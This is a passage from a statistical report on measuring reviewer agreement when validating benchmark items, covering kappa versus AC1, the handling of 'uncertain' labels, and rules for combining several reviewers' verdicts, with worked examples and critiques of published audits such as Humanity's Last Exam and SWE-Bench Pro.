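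People who prefer AC1 regard the fall as a defect, because the reviewers in the first two rows disagreed equally often and aren't responsible for the benchmark being sound. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found, in calculations for two reviewers and two labels, that the problem becomes noticeable once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. They suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

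The objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when reviewers rarely find the faults. In the third row, each reviewer flagged five items, with none in common. That is a poor result for a review meant to find faulty items, yet AC1 is slightly higher than in the second row. Two reviewers who label everything valid without reading it get an AC1 of 1, while their kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 100%.

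Even random labels can produce a high AC1. If two people each roll a ten-sided die for every item and label the item invalid on a one and valid otherwise, they will agree on about 82% of items. Kappa will be about 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be about 0.78. AC1 is high because its formula gives a low estimate of guessing when most labels are the same, even if every label is a guess.

The same difficulty appears in the data that Zec and colleagues use to recommend AC1. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by several features, including whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. For that feature, the paper reports an observed agreement of 84%, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. AC1 can't exceed the agreement used to calculate it, so the 84% must be a different measure. It matches the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, 48 of 57.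 The average agreement between pairs is 89%.

One evaluator chose "community" four times, another six times and the third never. Since the evaluators disagreed on nine trials, the two who used the label ten times between them must have given it to the same trial just once. Random choice would have produced at least one such overlap about 37% of the time, so the evaluators were barely better than chance at agreeing on which trials had randomised communities. The kappa of 0.04 reflects that fairly well, but it is imprecise, with a reported 95% interval from −1 to 1.

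For another feature, trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, which a reader could not tell from an AC1 of 0.78.

A benchmark team shouldn't rely on AC1 alone, but a low kappa based on a handful of invalid items isn't very informative either. Gwet describes a useful conditional analysis, which takes the items that one reviewer gave a particular label and shows how the others labelled them. In the 100-item table, Reviewer 1 labelled 12 items invalid, and Reviewer 2 agreed on seven of them (58%). The figure was 86% for valid items and 50% for uncertain ones. If a team publishes the whole three-by-three table, readers can calculate these figures and any coefficient they prefer.

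### Thirty questions about medical answers

*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on a review with three labels. Its benchmark has 100 questions whose answers depend on a patient's circumstances. For example, a CT scan is the usual test for suspected appendicitis in adults, but ultrasound is preferred for children. An AI model drafted the questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles, and members of the research team checked them.

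Three annotators with medical expertise then independently reviewed 30 of the questions. They labelled each reference answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, which correspond to valid, invalid and uncertain in this report. All three agreed on 66.7% of the questions, average agreement between pairs was 77.8%, and the reported AC1 was 0.67. The paper's reason for preferring AC1 is that kappa and alpha are unreliable when one label dominates.

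All three labels matched on twenty questions. The other ten must have each split two to one, with no question receiving all three labels, because the pairwise figure would otherwise be below 77.8%. So one expert disagreed with the other two on a third of the answers, even though the research team had already checked them. The two percentages don't show whether the dissenters thought an answer was wrong or just weren't sure.

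The AC1 value of 0.67 is puzzling. With three labels and 77.8% pairwise agreement, AC1 could be that low only if no label made up more than about half of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's concern about lopsided labels. S, which fixes chance agreement at one third, gives 0.67.

The annotators also judged whether each question was truly conditional, yes or no. They were unanimous on 29 of 30 questions, and the reported AC1 was 0.96. Setting chance agreement at one half, as S does for two labels, gives 0.96, whereas AC1 would be 0.98 if nearly all the labels were "yes". The reported coefficients therefore look more like S than AC1.

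The distinction matters because the agreement table doesn't show how often annotators used each label. If 80% of the labels for answer accuracy were "correct" and the rest were split evenly between the other two labels, AC1 would be 0.73 and Fleiss' kappa only 0.35. If all three labels were used equally often, both would be 0.67, and the published percentages are consistent with either case.

Thirty questions also leave a lot of room for sampling error. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, puts the true rate of unanimous agreement between 49% and 81% with 95% confidence. If chance agreement is fixed at one third and the three reviewers never split three ways, the coefficient S equals the share of unanimous items, so its interval is also 0.49 to 0.81.

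These intervals assume the 30 questions are a random sample from a very large supply. If they were a random sample from this benchmark of 100, the range for unanimous agreement would narrow to about 52% to 79%. Reviewing the other 70 questions would have removed this sampling error, but it wouldn't have shown how three other doctors would label the answers, because the calculation covers only the choice of questions.

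James urges researchers to report an interval with every agreement figure. In the 100-item table, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.48 is still wide, at roughly 0.31 to 0.65, even with more than three times as many items.

### A yes-or-no verdict and a finer label

Agreement also depends on how many labels the analyst keeps. A team might merge "uncertain" with "invalid", because it will keep only items that reviewers positively approve. Or it might merge "uncertain" with "valid", because it will remove only items with a definite fault. The 100-item table then gives:

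| Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, invalid, uncertain | 76% | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Valid, everything else | 80% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Invalid, everything else | 90% | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Merging labels can't lower raw agreement, because reviewers who chose the same label still agree after the merge. But merging also changes the agreement expected by chance, so a chance-corrected coefficient can rise or fall. Merging "uncertain" with "invalid" raises kappa and lowers AC1.

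*Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on both a binary verdict and finer labels. In composed image retrieval, a model receives a picture and a written change, such as "Add three more dogs", and must find the matching picture in a large collection. The researchers set aside queries that models could solve from the picture or the text alone, then audited 4,741 others from four benchmarks. They judged only 1,689 (35.6%) to be valid.

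Annotators could mark a query valid or assign one or more faults: bad text, a bad reference image, a wrong target image, or a request so broad that many images would satisfy it. There was no uncertain label. To measure agreement, nine annotators labelled the same 50 queries. On whether a query was valid or invalid, Fleiss' kappa was 0.456, alpha was 0.457, and all nine agreed on 44% of queries.

Exact agreement on the full set of fault labels was consistently lower than binary agreement. Two annotators may both reject a query but disagree about what needs repair, one because the target image is wrong and the other because the request is too broad. Binary agreement is the relevant measure for deciding which queries to keep, and Attimonelli and colleagues used it that way. A team planning to correct faulty items would need to look at the fault labels.

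Reviewers agreed on "too broad", however, about as well as they did on the overall verdict (kappa 0.447), probably because this fault accounted for most of the invalid queries. The researchers caution against reading much into agreement on the rarer faults. A fault that appears in one or two of 50 queries has the same problem as the "community" label in the clinical trials.

The definition of "too broad" probably also caused some of the disagreement. Annotators were supposed to reject a query if enough images in the collection plausibly satisfied it, and the audit generally used a cutoff of ten. Under that cutoff, two annotators who counted nine and ten plausible images would give the same query opposite labels. An uncertain label would have made some of these borderline cases visible in the data.

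The 44% is not directly comparable with the 66.7% for the medical questions, because nine people are less likely to all agree than three. Suppose each annotator independently gives an item its usual label 95% of the time. Three annotators would then all give the usual label on about 86% of items, and nine on about 63%. Expected pairwise agreement doesn't depend on the number of annotators.

Agreement also varied a lot between pairs of annotators. Cohen's kappa on the binary verdict ranged from 0.28 to 0.76 across the 36 possible pairs, with an average of 0.458. A study with only two of these annotators could have reported either extreme for the same queries and instructions.

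### What "moderate" and "substantial" rest on

Attimonelli and colleagues describe their agreement as "moderate", a term from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, a kappa below zero is "poor", 0.00 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and 0.81 to 1.00 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

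The boundaries are not based on evidence that labels become safe to use at 0.61, or that a given kappa leads to a given number of mistakes. They also don't account for how common each label is. In the earlier example, the two reviewers' 90% raw agreement counted as "substantial" when half the items were valid and "moderate" when 90% were.

Applying the scale to AC1 makes even less sense. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this inappropriate because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. The reviewers in the 100-item table would have "moderate" agreement according to kappa and "substantial" according to AC1. The two people rolling dice have an AC1 of 0.78, near the top of the "substantial" band, although their kappa is about 0.

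Jarmak argues that no universal threshold can work, because the acceptable level of agreement depends on the decision, the label frequencies, the number of labels and the consequences of a disagreement. She proposes instead that experts label a sample independently, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definitions and try again on new items. In one project she describes, six annotators repeated this until kappa reached 0.88, before the researchers tested an automated annotator. In a benchmark review, it would probably be most useful to discuss items that one reviewer labelled uncertain and another labelled valid, which are the largest group of disagreements in the 100-item table.

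## Agreement after uncertain labels are left out

Many teams calculate agreement only on items that every reviewer labelled valid or invalid, usually because they reason that an "uncertain" label gives no verdict to compare. Leaving out items with an "uncertain" label can change an agreement coefficient a great deal, in either direction.

### Why the coefficient can rise or fall

In the 100-item table, at least one reviewer chose "uncertain" for 27 items. Without them, 73 remain.

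| | Reviewer 2: valid | Reviewer 2: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: valid | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Reviewer 1: invalid | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 63 | 10 | 73 |

The reviewers agree on 67 of the 73 remaining items, so raw agreement rises from 76% to 92%. Chance agreement is now (63/73)² + (10/73)² = 0.764, and kappa is (0.918 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.65, up from 0.48. AC1 rises from 0.69 to 0.89.

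Agreement rises to 92% because leaving out the uncertain items removes 18 of the reviewers' 24 disagreements by definition, not because the reviewers became more consistent. The 92% is how often they agree when both label an item valid or invalid. If they had also had to choose one of those labels for the 27 items that at least one of them marked uncertain, they would have agreed on between 67 and 94 of the 100 items. To reach 92, they would have had to agree on 25 of those 27.

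Now suppose two other reviewers both label 70 items valid and 20 uncertain. On the remaining ten, one chooses valid and the other invalid, with each reviewer choosing valid five times. Raw agreement is 90%, chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.05² + 0.20² = 0.605, and kappa is 0.75. Without the 20 uncertain items, the reviewers agree on 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Each labels 75 of those 80 valid, so chance agreement is 88.3%, slightly higher than their raw agreement, and kappa falls to −0.07.

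The formula for kappa explains both results. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the change in kappa depends on which of the two shrinks by the larger proportion.

| | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, all 100 items | 24.0% | 46.3% | 0.48 |
| First pair, 73 decided items | 8.2% | 23.6% | 0.65 |
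| Second pair, all 100 items | 10.0% | 39.5% | 0.75 |
| Second pair, 80 decided items | 12.5% | 11.7% | −0.07 |

For the first pair, observed disagreement falls by two-thirds and expected disagreement by about half, so kappa rises. For the second pair, expected disagreement falls by 70% while observed disagreement goes up.

The lower figure is more useful for the second pair. Those reviewers agreed perfectly about which items were uncertain, but each flagged five items as invalid and they had none in common. A team that saw only the kappa of 0.75 would miss this disagreement.

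Raw agreement follows a simpler rule:

change in raw agreement = share of items left out × (agreement on the kept items − agreement on the omitted items)

For the first pair this is 0.27 × (0.918 − 0.333), or 16 percentage points. Raw agreement therefore rises whenever the reviewers agreed less often on the omitted items than on the rest, as one would expect of difficult items. Kappa can still fall. For example, if two reviewers label 100 items, they might agree that 80 are valid and 10 are uncertain. On four items one reviewer chooses valid and the other invalid, with each choosing invalid twice. On the other six one chooses valid and the other uncertain, with each choosing uncertain three times. Leaving out every item that either reviewer labeled uncertain raises raw agreement from 90% to 95% and lowers kappa from 0.62 to −0.02.

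Negative kappa values like these occur in real data when one label dominates. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal issues from court judgments and gave almost all of them a 4 or a 5. They gave the same rating for the form of the summary on 78.6% of 28 issues and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

*But what is your honest answer?* (2025) reports mixed results from leaving out ambiguous questions. Annotators judged AI models' answers for correctness and manipulativeness. The researchers then left out four categories of question they considered ambiguous, which reduced the set from 130 questions to 90. Alpha rose for the two ordered ratings, from 0.20 to 0.23 and from 0.12 to 0.17. Agreement fell slightly on three of the four single-choice judgements and stayed the same on the fourth. The intervals overlap so much that none of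 these changes means much, but the results do not support the idea that removing ambiguous material reliably improves agreement coefficients.

### How alpha treats a missing label

If an analyst codes "uncertain" as missing, Krippendorff's alpha omits those labels when it counts pairs, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing private information from documents, gives the version for two labels. With valid and invalid as the labels, it is:

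observed disagreement = (1/n) × sum over items of 2vi / (m − 1)

Here v and i are the numbers of valid and invalid labels on an item, m is their sum, and n is the total number of labels on items with at least two. Items with only one label don't count, even towards the expected disagreement.

If one of the two reviewers marks an item "uncertain", only one label is left and there is nothing to compare it with, so the item drops out of the calculation. Alpha for the 100-item table is therefore the same as for the 73-item table, 0.65.

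When one of three reviewers labels an item uncertain, the other two labels can still be compared. An item labelled valid, valid and uncertain counts as complete agreement, although only one of its three pairs would match if "uncertain" were a separate category. An item labelled valid, invalid and uncertain counts as complete disagreement. An item is left out only if at least two reviewers label it uncertain. Adding a third reviewer therefore keeps more items in the calculation, but some of them count as unanimous even though one reviewer was uncertain.

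*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models help with legitimate security work and refuse dangerous requests. For each of 430 software flaws, three security experts rated on a scale from 1 to 4 how far a minimal demonstration of the flaw would take an attacker towards a working attack. These ratings describe the risk of a request, not the validity of a benchmark item. The experts were uncertain in 24 of their 1,290 judgments.

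Three labels on each of 430 tasks make 1,290 pairs, and the researchers counted 1,242 after leaving out the 24 uncertain labels. The difference of 48 is exactly two pairs for each uncertain label, so no task can have had more than one. All 430 tasks stayed in the calculation, and alpha was 0.615. With only two experts, leaving out 24 uncertain labels on different tasks would have removed those tasks from the calculation.

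Fleiss' kappa in its usual form requires the same number of labels for every item, so analysts often drop items with missing labels. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, with three AI models as the raters. The models answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, and each model's label was the option it chose. For 154 questions, gpt-5-nano answered in prose, and a program could not extract an option from it. Fleiss' kappa on the other 1,346 questions was 0.544.

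Degtiarev and colleagues state that the missing answers were not random and that the figure describes only the complete cases. Few other studies are that explicit. Using alpha would have kept the 154 questions, because the other two models gave readable answers to all of them, but it could not have recovered gpt-5-nano's missing answers.

### How much reviewers agree when they are unsure

When a reviewer marks an item "uncertain" instead of valid or invalid, nobody can check whether her verdict would have matched a colleague's. Some studies avoid this problem by asking reviewers for a verdict and, separately, how confident they are, so analysts can calculate agreement on the doubtful items too.

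*VeriTrail* reports agreement separately for claims with and without uncertain labels. Up to five annotators judged whether news articles supported each of 560 claims, and each annotator could use a separate column to mark a label as uncertain. Alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims that no annotator had marked as uncertain, and 0.38 for the rest. *VeriTrail* quotes a wider gap from AmbiFC, an earlier fact-checking dataset, with 0.55 for high-certainty claims and 0.21 for low-certainty ones. Both datasets label claims, not benchmark items, but checking a claim against articles is a lot like checking a reference answer against sources.

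Leaving out the claims with any expressed doubt raises Krippendorff's alpha from well below the lowest conventional threshold to just above it, at 0.68. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026) gives the usual thresholds. An alpha above 0.8 indicates reliable labels, and 0.67 is often the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. These thresholds are only conventions, but a team that published the 0.68 alone would meet the lower one even though its full set of labels does not. *VeriTrail* gives all three figures.

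The number of annotators also affects how many claims such a rule removes. With five annotators, a claim goes in the uncertain group if even one of them is unsure. If their doubts were independent, each would need to mark only 11% of claims as uncertain for 44% to end up in that group. With two annotators marking claims at the same rate, 21% would. Figures for decided items are therefore hard to compare between studies with different numbers of annotators, even when the annotators are equally cautious.

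Leaving out doubtful cases made much less difference in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026). Three coders, working in pairs, decided whether newspaper articles were about uncertainty over economic policy and scored their own confidence. They agreed on 87.5% of 120 articles, and on 89.7% of the 107 for which both coders gave a confidence score of at least 2. These figures imply that they agreed on nine of the 13 omitted articles, or 69%. As in *VeriTrail*, people agreed less when they were unsure, but omitting so few articles changed overall agreement by only about two points.

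### When the omitted category is large

In one analysis in *Beyond the Keyword*, Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) omitted almost half of their data. They collected 1,000 Arabic posts from Twitter/X containing the word *qalaq*, which means anxiety or worry. Two native speakers sorted the posts by purpose, such as personal distress, political concern, religious coping or humour. A sixth category, "not interpretable", covered everything else, including readable advertisements, so it only partly resembles an uncertain label. The labels also concern the meaning of posts, not whether a benchmark item is sound.

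The annotators agreed on 51.1% of the 1,000 posts, with a kappa of 0.378. Kappa was 0.514 on the 513 posts that neither annotator had put in the residual category. According to the published counts, they agreed on 322 of those 513 posts (63%) and on 189 of the 487 left out (39%). Chance agreement rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, so almost all of the rise in kappa comes from higher raw agreement.

In a later review, two of the researchers went through all 1,000 posts and settled on a final label for each. They left only 150 posts in the residual category, so at least 337 of the 487 omitted posts received one of the other five labels. Many of these were ordinary posts that at least one annotator had misfiled, partly because the instructions mentioned news reports under two different categories.

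The review also changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the annotators had agreed (23.5%). It changed about half of the labels on posts that both annotators had called "not interpretable" (96 of 189), but only 7% of the other agreed labels (24 of 322). In this dataset, two matching "not interpretable" labels were weak evidence that the label was right. The final labels are also open to dispute. The reviewers had seen the original labels, and an additional annotator who had not seen them agreed with the final labels on only 60.5% of a random sample of 200 posts.

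### Exclusions made before the calculation

Some studies report agreement only for the items left after a first round of removals, so readers have to reconstruct the figure for the full set. *URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to do this. The benchmark includes Urdu exam questions that came without answer keys, so two annotators who knew the subject chose an answer to each. The labels are therefore answers rather than judgments of validity, although annotators could also flag a question as faulty or mark it unsure.

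Of 17,565 questions, the researchers set aside 1,247 that were flagged, 243 marked unsure and five with only one annotation. The annotators agreed on 14,459 of the remaining 16,070, or 90.0%. Those 14,459 questions are 82.3% of the original 17,565.

The second percentage counts a flagged question as a failure to agree, even when both annotators flagged it for the same misprint and therefore agree about it. Unsure answers can't account for much of the gap between the two percentages. Putting back only those 243 questions, and counting them all as disagreements, would still leave agreement at 88.6%. Most of the gap comes from the flags, which are closer to "invalid" than to "uncertain".

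Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured agreement about item quality in *WirelessMathBench-XL*. Five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers screened problems in the mathematics of wireless communication and scored them from 1 to 5, with 3 as the minimum for inclusion. Li, Liu and colleagues left out the 1,496 of 9,222 screening records that had no score. A blank could mean that the reviewer was unsure or simply moved on, so it isn't safe to treat the blanks as uncertain labels.

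Even without the blanks, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to include a problem only 64.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.164. Li and colleagues say that these values do not establish high reliability and that readers should treat them conservatively. About 45% of the 882 disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, the scores on either side of the cutoff.

Suppose the form had offered an uncertain label, and at least one reviewer had used it in each of those borderline disagreements but nowhere else. Leaving out the uncertain cases would then have raised agreement from the published 64% to 77%, without any change in the reviewers' opinions of the problems. In practice, reviewers would also have used the label on some problems they agreed about, so the rise would probably have been smaller.

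Leaving out even a few items can also change alpha substantially when faults are rare. *BenchBench* (2026) tests how well AI models write benchmark items, and two people checked 150 of those items for fatal flaws. Both fully labelled 146 of them. They agreed on 97.3% of these, but alpha was only 0.32. At least one person found a fatal flaw in five items, and the figures imply that both did so in just one. If both had found fatal flaws in all four missing items, which made up less than 3% of the sample, alpha would have been about 0.70. If they had disagreed on all four, it would have been about 0.18.

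### When leaving them out is justified

The best reason to leave out uncertain items is to find where reviewers disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues call their 0.514 a diagnostic that helps to "localize disagreement", and say that it does not estimate the agreement that better instructions would produce. Locating disagreement this way requires agreement figures both with and without the uncertain items. For the first pair of reviewers above, kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.65 because they seldom contradict each other and mostly differ about when to choose "uncertain". Clearer instructions on that choice would probably help them. The second pair needs to discuss what makes an item invalid.

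Leaving out uncertain items also makes sense if someone else will settle all of them. For example, a team might send an item to a senior reviewer whenever either of the first two reviewers is uncertain. Agreement on the remaining items then indicates how consistent the labels assigned without the senior reviewer are, but it does not cover the labels that the senior reviewer will supply.

Leaving out uncertain labels can also be defended on statistical grounds. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (2019), de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues used simulations to compare several ways to calculate kappa when ratings are missing. They recommend leaving out every item with a missing rating if ratings are missing either completely at random or in a way that depends on the rating itself. Counting "missing" as one more category was "rather heavily biased" and often produced large errors.

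This argument is good when "uncertain" means the reviewer reached no verdict, as with the mathematician who couldn't judge a topology question. It doesn't apply to the chemist who found the oganesson question ambiguous. Counting her label as a separate category introduces no bias, and leaving it out discards a real observation.

Even when verdicts are missing, an analyst has to consider why. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) notes that its formulas for missing ratings assume the available data are representative of the full data. For "uncertain" labels, the lower agreement on doubtful claims in *VeriTrail* is direct evidence against that assumption. De Raadt's dissertation, *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, also notes that raters may leave a unit unrated because they don't fully understand a category.

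An agreement coefficient for the remaining items doesn't show how many items were left out. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, found this problem in Italy's national research assessments. The government's evaluation agency compared peer reviewers' scores for journal articles with scores from a formula based on citations and the journal's standing. The formula returned "inconclusive" when the two indicators conflicted. In the second of two experiments, some reviewers also refused to take part, and the agency did not account for the missing scores when it calculated agreement. According to the 2018 version of the paper, a kappa that ignores the number of inconclusive or missing ratings may not be satisfactory.

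One alternative in that literature still measures agreement on the items both reviewers decided, but estimates chance agreement from all of each reviewer's valid and invalid labels. In the 100-item table, each reviewer labelled 70 items valid and 12 invalid. Chance agreement is then 0.75 and kappa is 0.67, compared with a kappa of 0.65 using only the 73 items both decided. The change makes little difference here, and it can't show how the reviewers would have decided the items they marked uncertain.

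A team can avoid most of these difficulties by calculating agreement before it removes anything. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, three annotators per language labelled the kind of knowledge each question required, and the researchers calculated agreement on those raw labels before any later review. They separately reported excluding 23 questions with unresolved ties from the main analysis, 13 of them from a single language.

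## Turning several reviewers' labels into one verdict

A benchmark team has to decide whether to keep, repair or remove each item, so it must turn the reviewers' labels into one verdict. The verdict can depend on the method, as the oganesson question shows. One chemist labelled it valid, one invalid and one uncertain, so there is no majority. A team that removes every item with an objection would remove it. A team that requires all three reviewers to agree would leave it uncertain, and a team that asks a fourth chemist would let that chemist's label decide.

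### Four rules and one set of labels

With three reviewers, the common combination rules work like this:

- Majority. The label that at least two reviewers chose becomes the verdict. If all three labels differ, the verdict is uncertain.
- Unanimity. An item is valid or invalid only if all three reviewers chose that label. Every other item is uncertain.
- Any single objection. One invalid label makes the item invalid. An item without one gets the majority label.
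- Adjudication. A further expert settles the items on which the reviewers disagreed or were unsure.

Three reviewers can produce ten patterns of labels if their order doesn't matter. The table applies the first three rules to 100 invented items.

| Labels from three reviewers | Items | Majority | Unanimity | Any single objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, valid, valid | 55 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
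| Valid, valid, uncertain | 14 | Valid | Uncertain | Valid |
| Valid, valid, invalid | 8 | Valid | Uncertain | Invalid |
| Valid, uncertain, uncertain | 4 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Valid, uncertain, invalid | 5 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Invalid |
| Valid, invalid, invalid | 3 | Invalid | Uncertain | Invalid |
| Uncertain, uncertain, uncertain | 2 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
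| Uncertain, uncertain, invalid | 2 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Invalid |
| Uncertain, invalid, invalid | 3 | Invalid | Uncertain | Invalid |
| Invalid, invalid, invalid | 4 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

Here are the totals, with two further rows explained below.

| Rule | Valid | Invalid | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 77 | 10 | 13 |
| Majority of the decided labels | 81 | 12 | 7 |
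| Unanimity | 55 | 4 | 41 |
| Any single objection | 69 | 25 | 6 |
| Adjudication of all 41 unsettled items | 55 to 96 | 4 to 45 | 0 |

In the second row, the team discards uncertain labels and takes a majority of the rest. The four items labelled valid, uncertain and uncertain then count as valid on the basis of a single label. The final list would not distinguish them from the 55 items that every reviewer labelled valid.

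Under the single-objection rule, the team also has to decide whether an uncertain label counts as an objection. In the table, it doesn't. If it did, the team would keep only the 55 items that all three reviewers labelled valid, and remove 45.

For the last row, the adjudicator sees every item that the reviewers didn't unanimously call valid or invalid, and must choose one or the other. Her choices could put the valid share anywhere from 55% to 96%. Sending her only the 13 items left uncertain by a majority vote would narrow the range to 77–90%, but the eight items that two reviewers approved and one rejected would then count as valid without her review.

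### The mistakes each rule lets through

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. Each of three reviewers objects to 60% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones. They work independently and never use the uncertain label. If p is the chance that one reviewer objects to an item, the chance that at least one of the three objects is 1 − (1 − p)³, and the chance that at least two do is 3p² − 2p³.

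| Rule for removing an item | Sound items removed | Faulty items removed | Share of benchmark removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single objection | 128 | 94 | 22% |
| Majority objects | 7 | 65 | 7% |
| All three object | 0 | 22 | 2% |
| Any single objection, then an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time | 13 | 84 | 10% |

The true share of faulty items is 10%. The single-objection rule removes nearly all of them, but most of the items it removes are sound, so it gives an estimate more than double the true share. A majority vote removes very few sound items but misses a third of the faulty ones. The review that produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 used a single-objection rule, which suits a team that has plenty of items and mainly wants to avoid bad ones, but is less useful for estimating how many items are bad.

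Figures based on single objections also rise with the number of reviewers. In this example, five reviewers would wrongly object to 23% of the sound items between them, compared with 14% for three. Real reviewers' errors aren't independent, though. If a fault can be found only by reading an obscure paper, all five will probably miss it, so extra reviewers find fewer faults than the formula predicts.

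Adjudication does best here only because the adjudicator is so accurate. If she were right 70% of the time, the team would still remove about 10% of the benchmark, but 39 of the 104 removed items would be sound. The overall figure can therefore be accurate even when many verdicts on individual items are wrong.

### 18% or 25% of the same questions

In Phan and colleagues' check of Humanity's Last Exam, the choice of rule changed a published figure. Before release, they ran two audits, each on a sample of 300 questions. Experts from leading US research universities reviewed the questions, and each question's author could answer objections. After the first audit, the team removed or revised questions with weaknesses like those the reviewers had found, such as a reliance on rounded numbers, and drew a new sample. The second audit gave an estimated "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the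 public questions. No whole number out of 300 gives 15.4%, so the estimate must use a slightly different total or an adjustment that the paper doesn't describe. Allowing only for sampling error, the rate is between roughly 12% and 20%.

FutureHouse's criticism of the chemistry and biology answers prompted another review, which covered biology, chemistry and health questions. The disagreement rate was about 18%. Phan and colleagues say it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. They don't state how many questions were reviewed, how many experts saw each one, or how they decided which questions counted towards the 18%.

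The count therefore left out 7 of every 25 questions with at least one dissenter. Phan and colleagues defend this with cases in which one reviewer found something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. In those cases the dissenter was wrong, and letting the objection stand would have recorded a fault that didn't exist.

They also call the 25% the result of a "single-reviewer methodology", which isn't quite right. It is the share of questions to which at least one panel member objected, and a lone reviewer would usually flag fewer. If three experts had seen each question and a simple majority vote, without the authors' replies, had produced the 18%, one expert picked at random would have flagged between 14% and 20%. A review with one expert per question could therefore have produced a figure close to the 18%.

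The question authors' replies make the 18% harder to interpret. An author knows the question best and may have evidence that reviewers lack, but she also has reasons to defend it, since an accepted question brought co-authorship and could win up to $5,000. Authors replied only to objections, so their replies could clear a sound question that a reviewer had wrongly disputed, but a faulty question that every reviewer had passed was not checked again.

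Some questions rest on their writers' own hands-on experiments, which Phan and colleagues say outside reviewers often find difficult to verify. Many of those questions would be most accurately labeled uncertain. The 18% disagreement rate doesn't count uncertain cases separately, so the remaining 82% of questions may include some that no reviewer could confirm.

### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

In OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents and the researcher counted 200 of the 286 flagged tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731 public tasks), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI gives a headline estimate of about 30% but doesn't explain how it combined the two counts. Their midpoint is 30.7%.

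The two groups had somewhat different evidence. The agents could run tests and search the project's code, which often resolves ambiguities in the task description. The researcher then received summaries of several agents' investigations of each task. The engineers formed their first judgement without the surrounding code, so they may have counted some ambiguities that the code would have resolved. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two reviews differed most on tests that check too little.

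The published totals also limit how much the reviews can have agreed. The two lists contain 200 and 249 of the 286 tasks, so at least 163 tasks (200 + 249 − 286) and at most 200 must be on both.

| Tasks counted as broken | Number | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews must agree | 163 to 200 | 22% to 27% |
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 27% |
| Engineers | 249 | 34% |
| Either review is enough | 249 to 286 | 34% to 39% |

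The reviews gave the same verdict on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks, depending on the overlap. OpenAI reports a different measure, which is that the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases with the categories of fault that the agents identified, such as overly strict tests or a misleading description. How strong this agreement is depends on what counted as an overlap. There were five engineers, and each could choose several categories for a task. If a match with any one engineer was enough, five people each picking one of the four main categories at random would match the agents about 76% of the time. If the match had to be with the engineers' most common category, random picking would succeed about a quarter of the time, and 74% would be a strong result.

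OpenAI doesn't give the rule that turned five engineers' labels into one verdict either, though the rule seems to have mattered. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. If the most common label had decided the verdict, the engineers would have cleared none of them, and the broken share would have been as high as 39%. Yet they left 37 of these tasks out of their count of broken tasks. Those 37 may have had only minor faults according to the severity ratings, the votes may have been split among several categories, or further review may have cleared them.

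OpenAI doesn't report how many disputed or low-confidence tasks went to that further review, or what the outcomes were. All five engineers could have considered nearly all of the 249 tasks broken, or they could have been split or unsure about a hundred of them until someone settled the matter. Judging how clear-cut the faults were would require the labels from before the escalation, because afterwards every task is labelled either broken or not.

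In an earlier OpenAI audit, described in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and a second team checked any issue that an engineer had flagged. With six reviewers, this is a good safeguard against unfounded objections. Like the authors' replies for Humanity's Last Exam, it works in only one direction, since the second team could withdraw a fault but had no reason to look at a task that all the engineers had passed.

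### Two reviewers for every item, or for some

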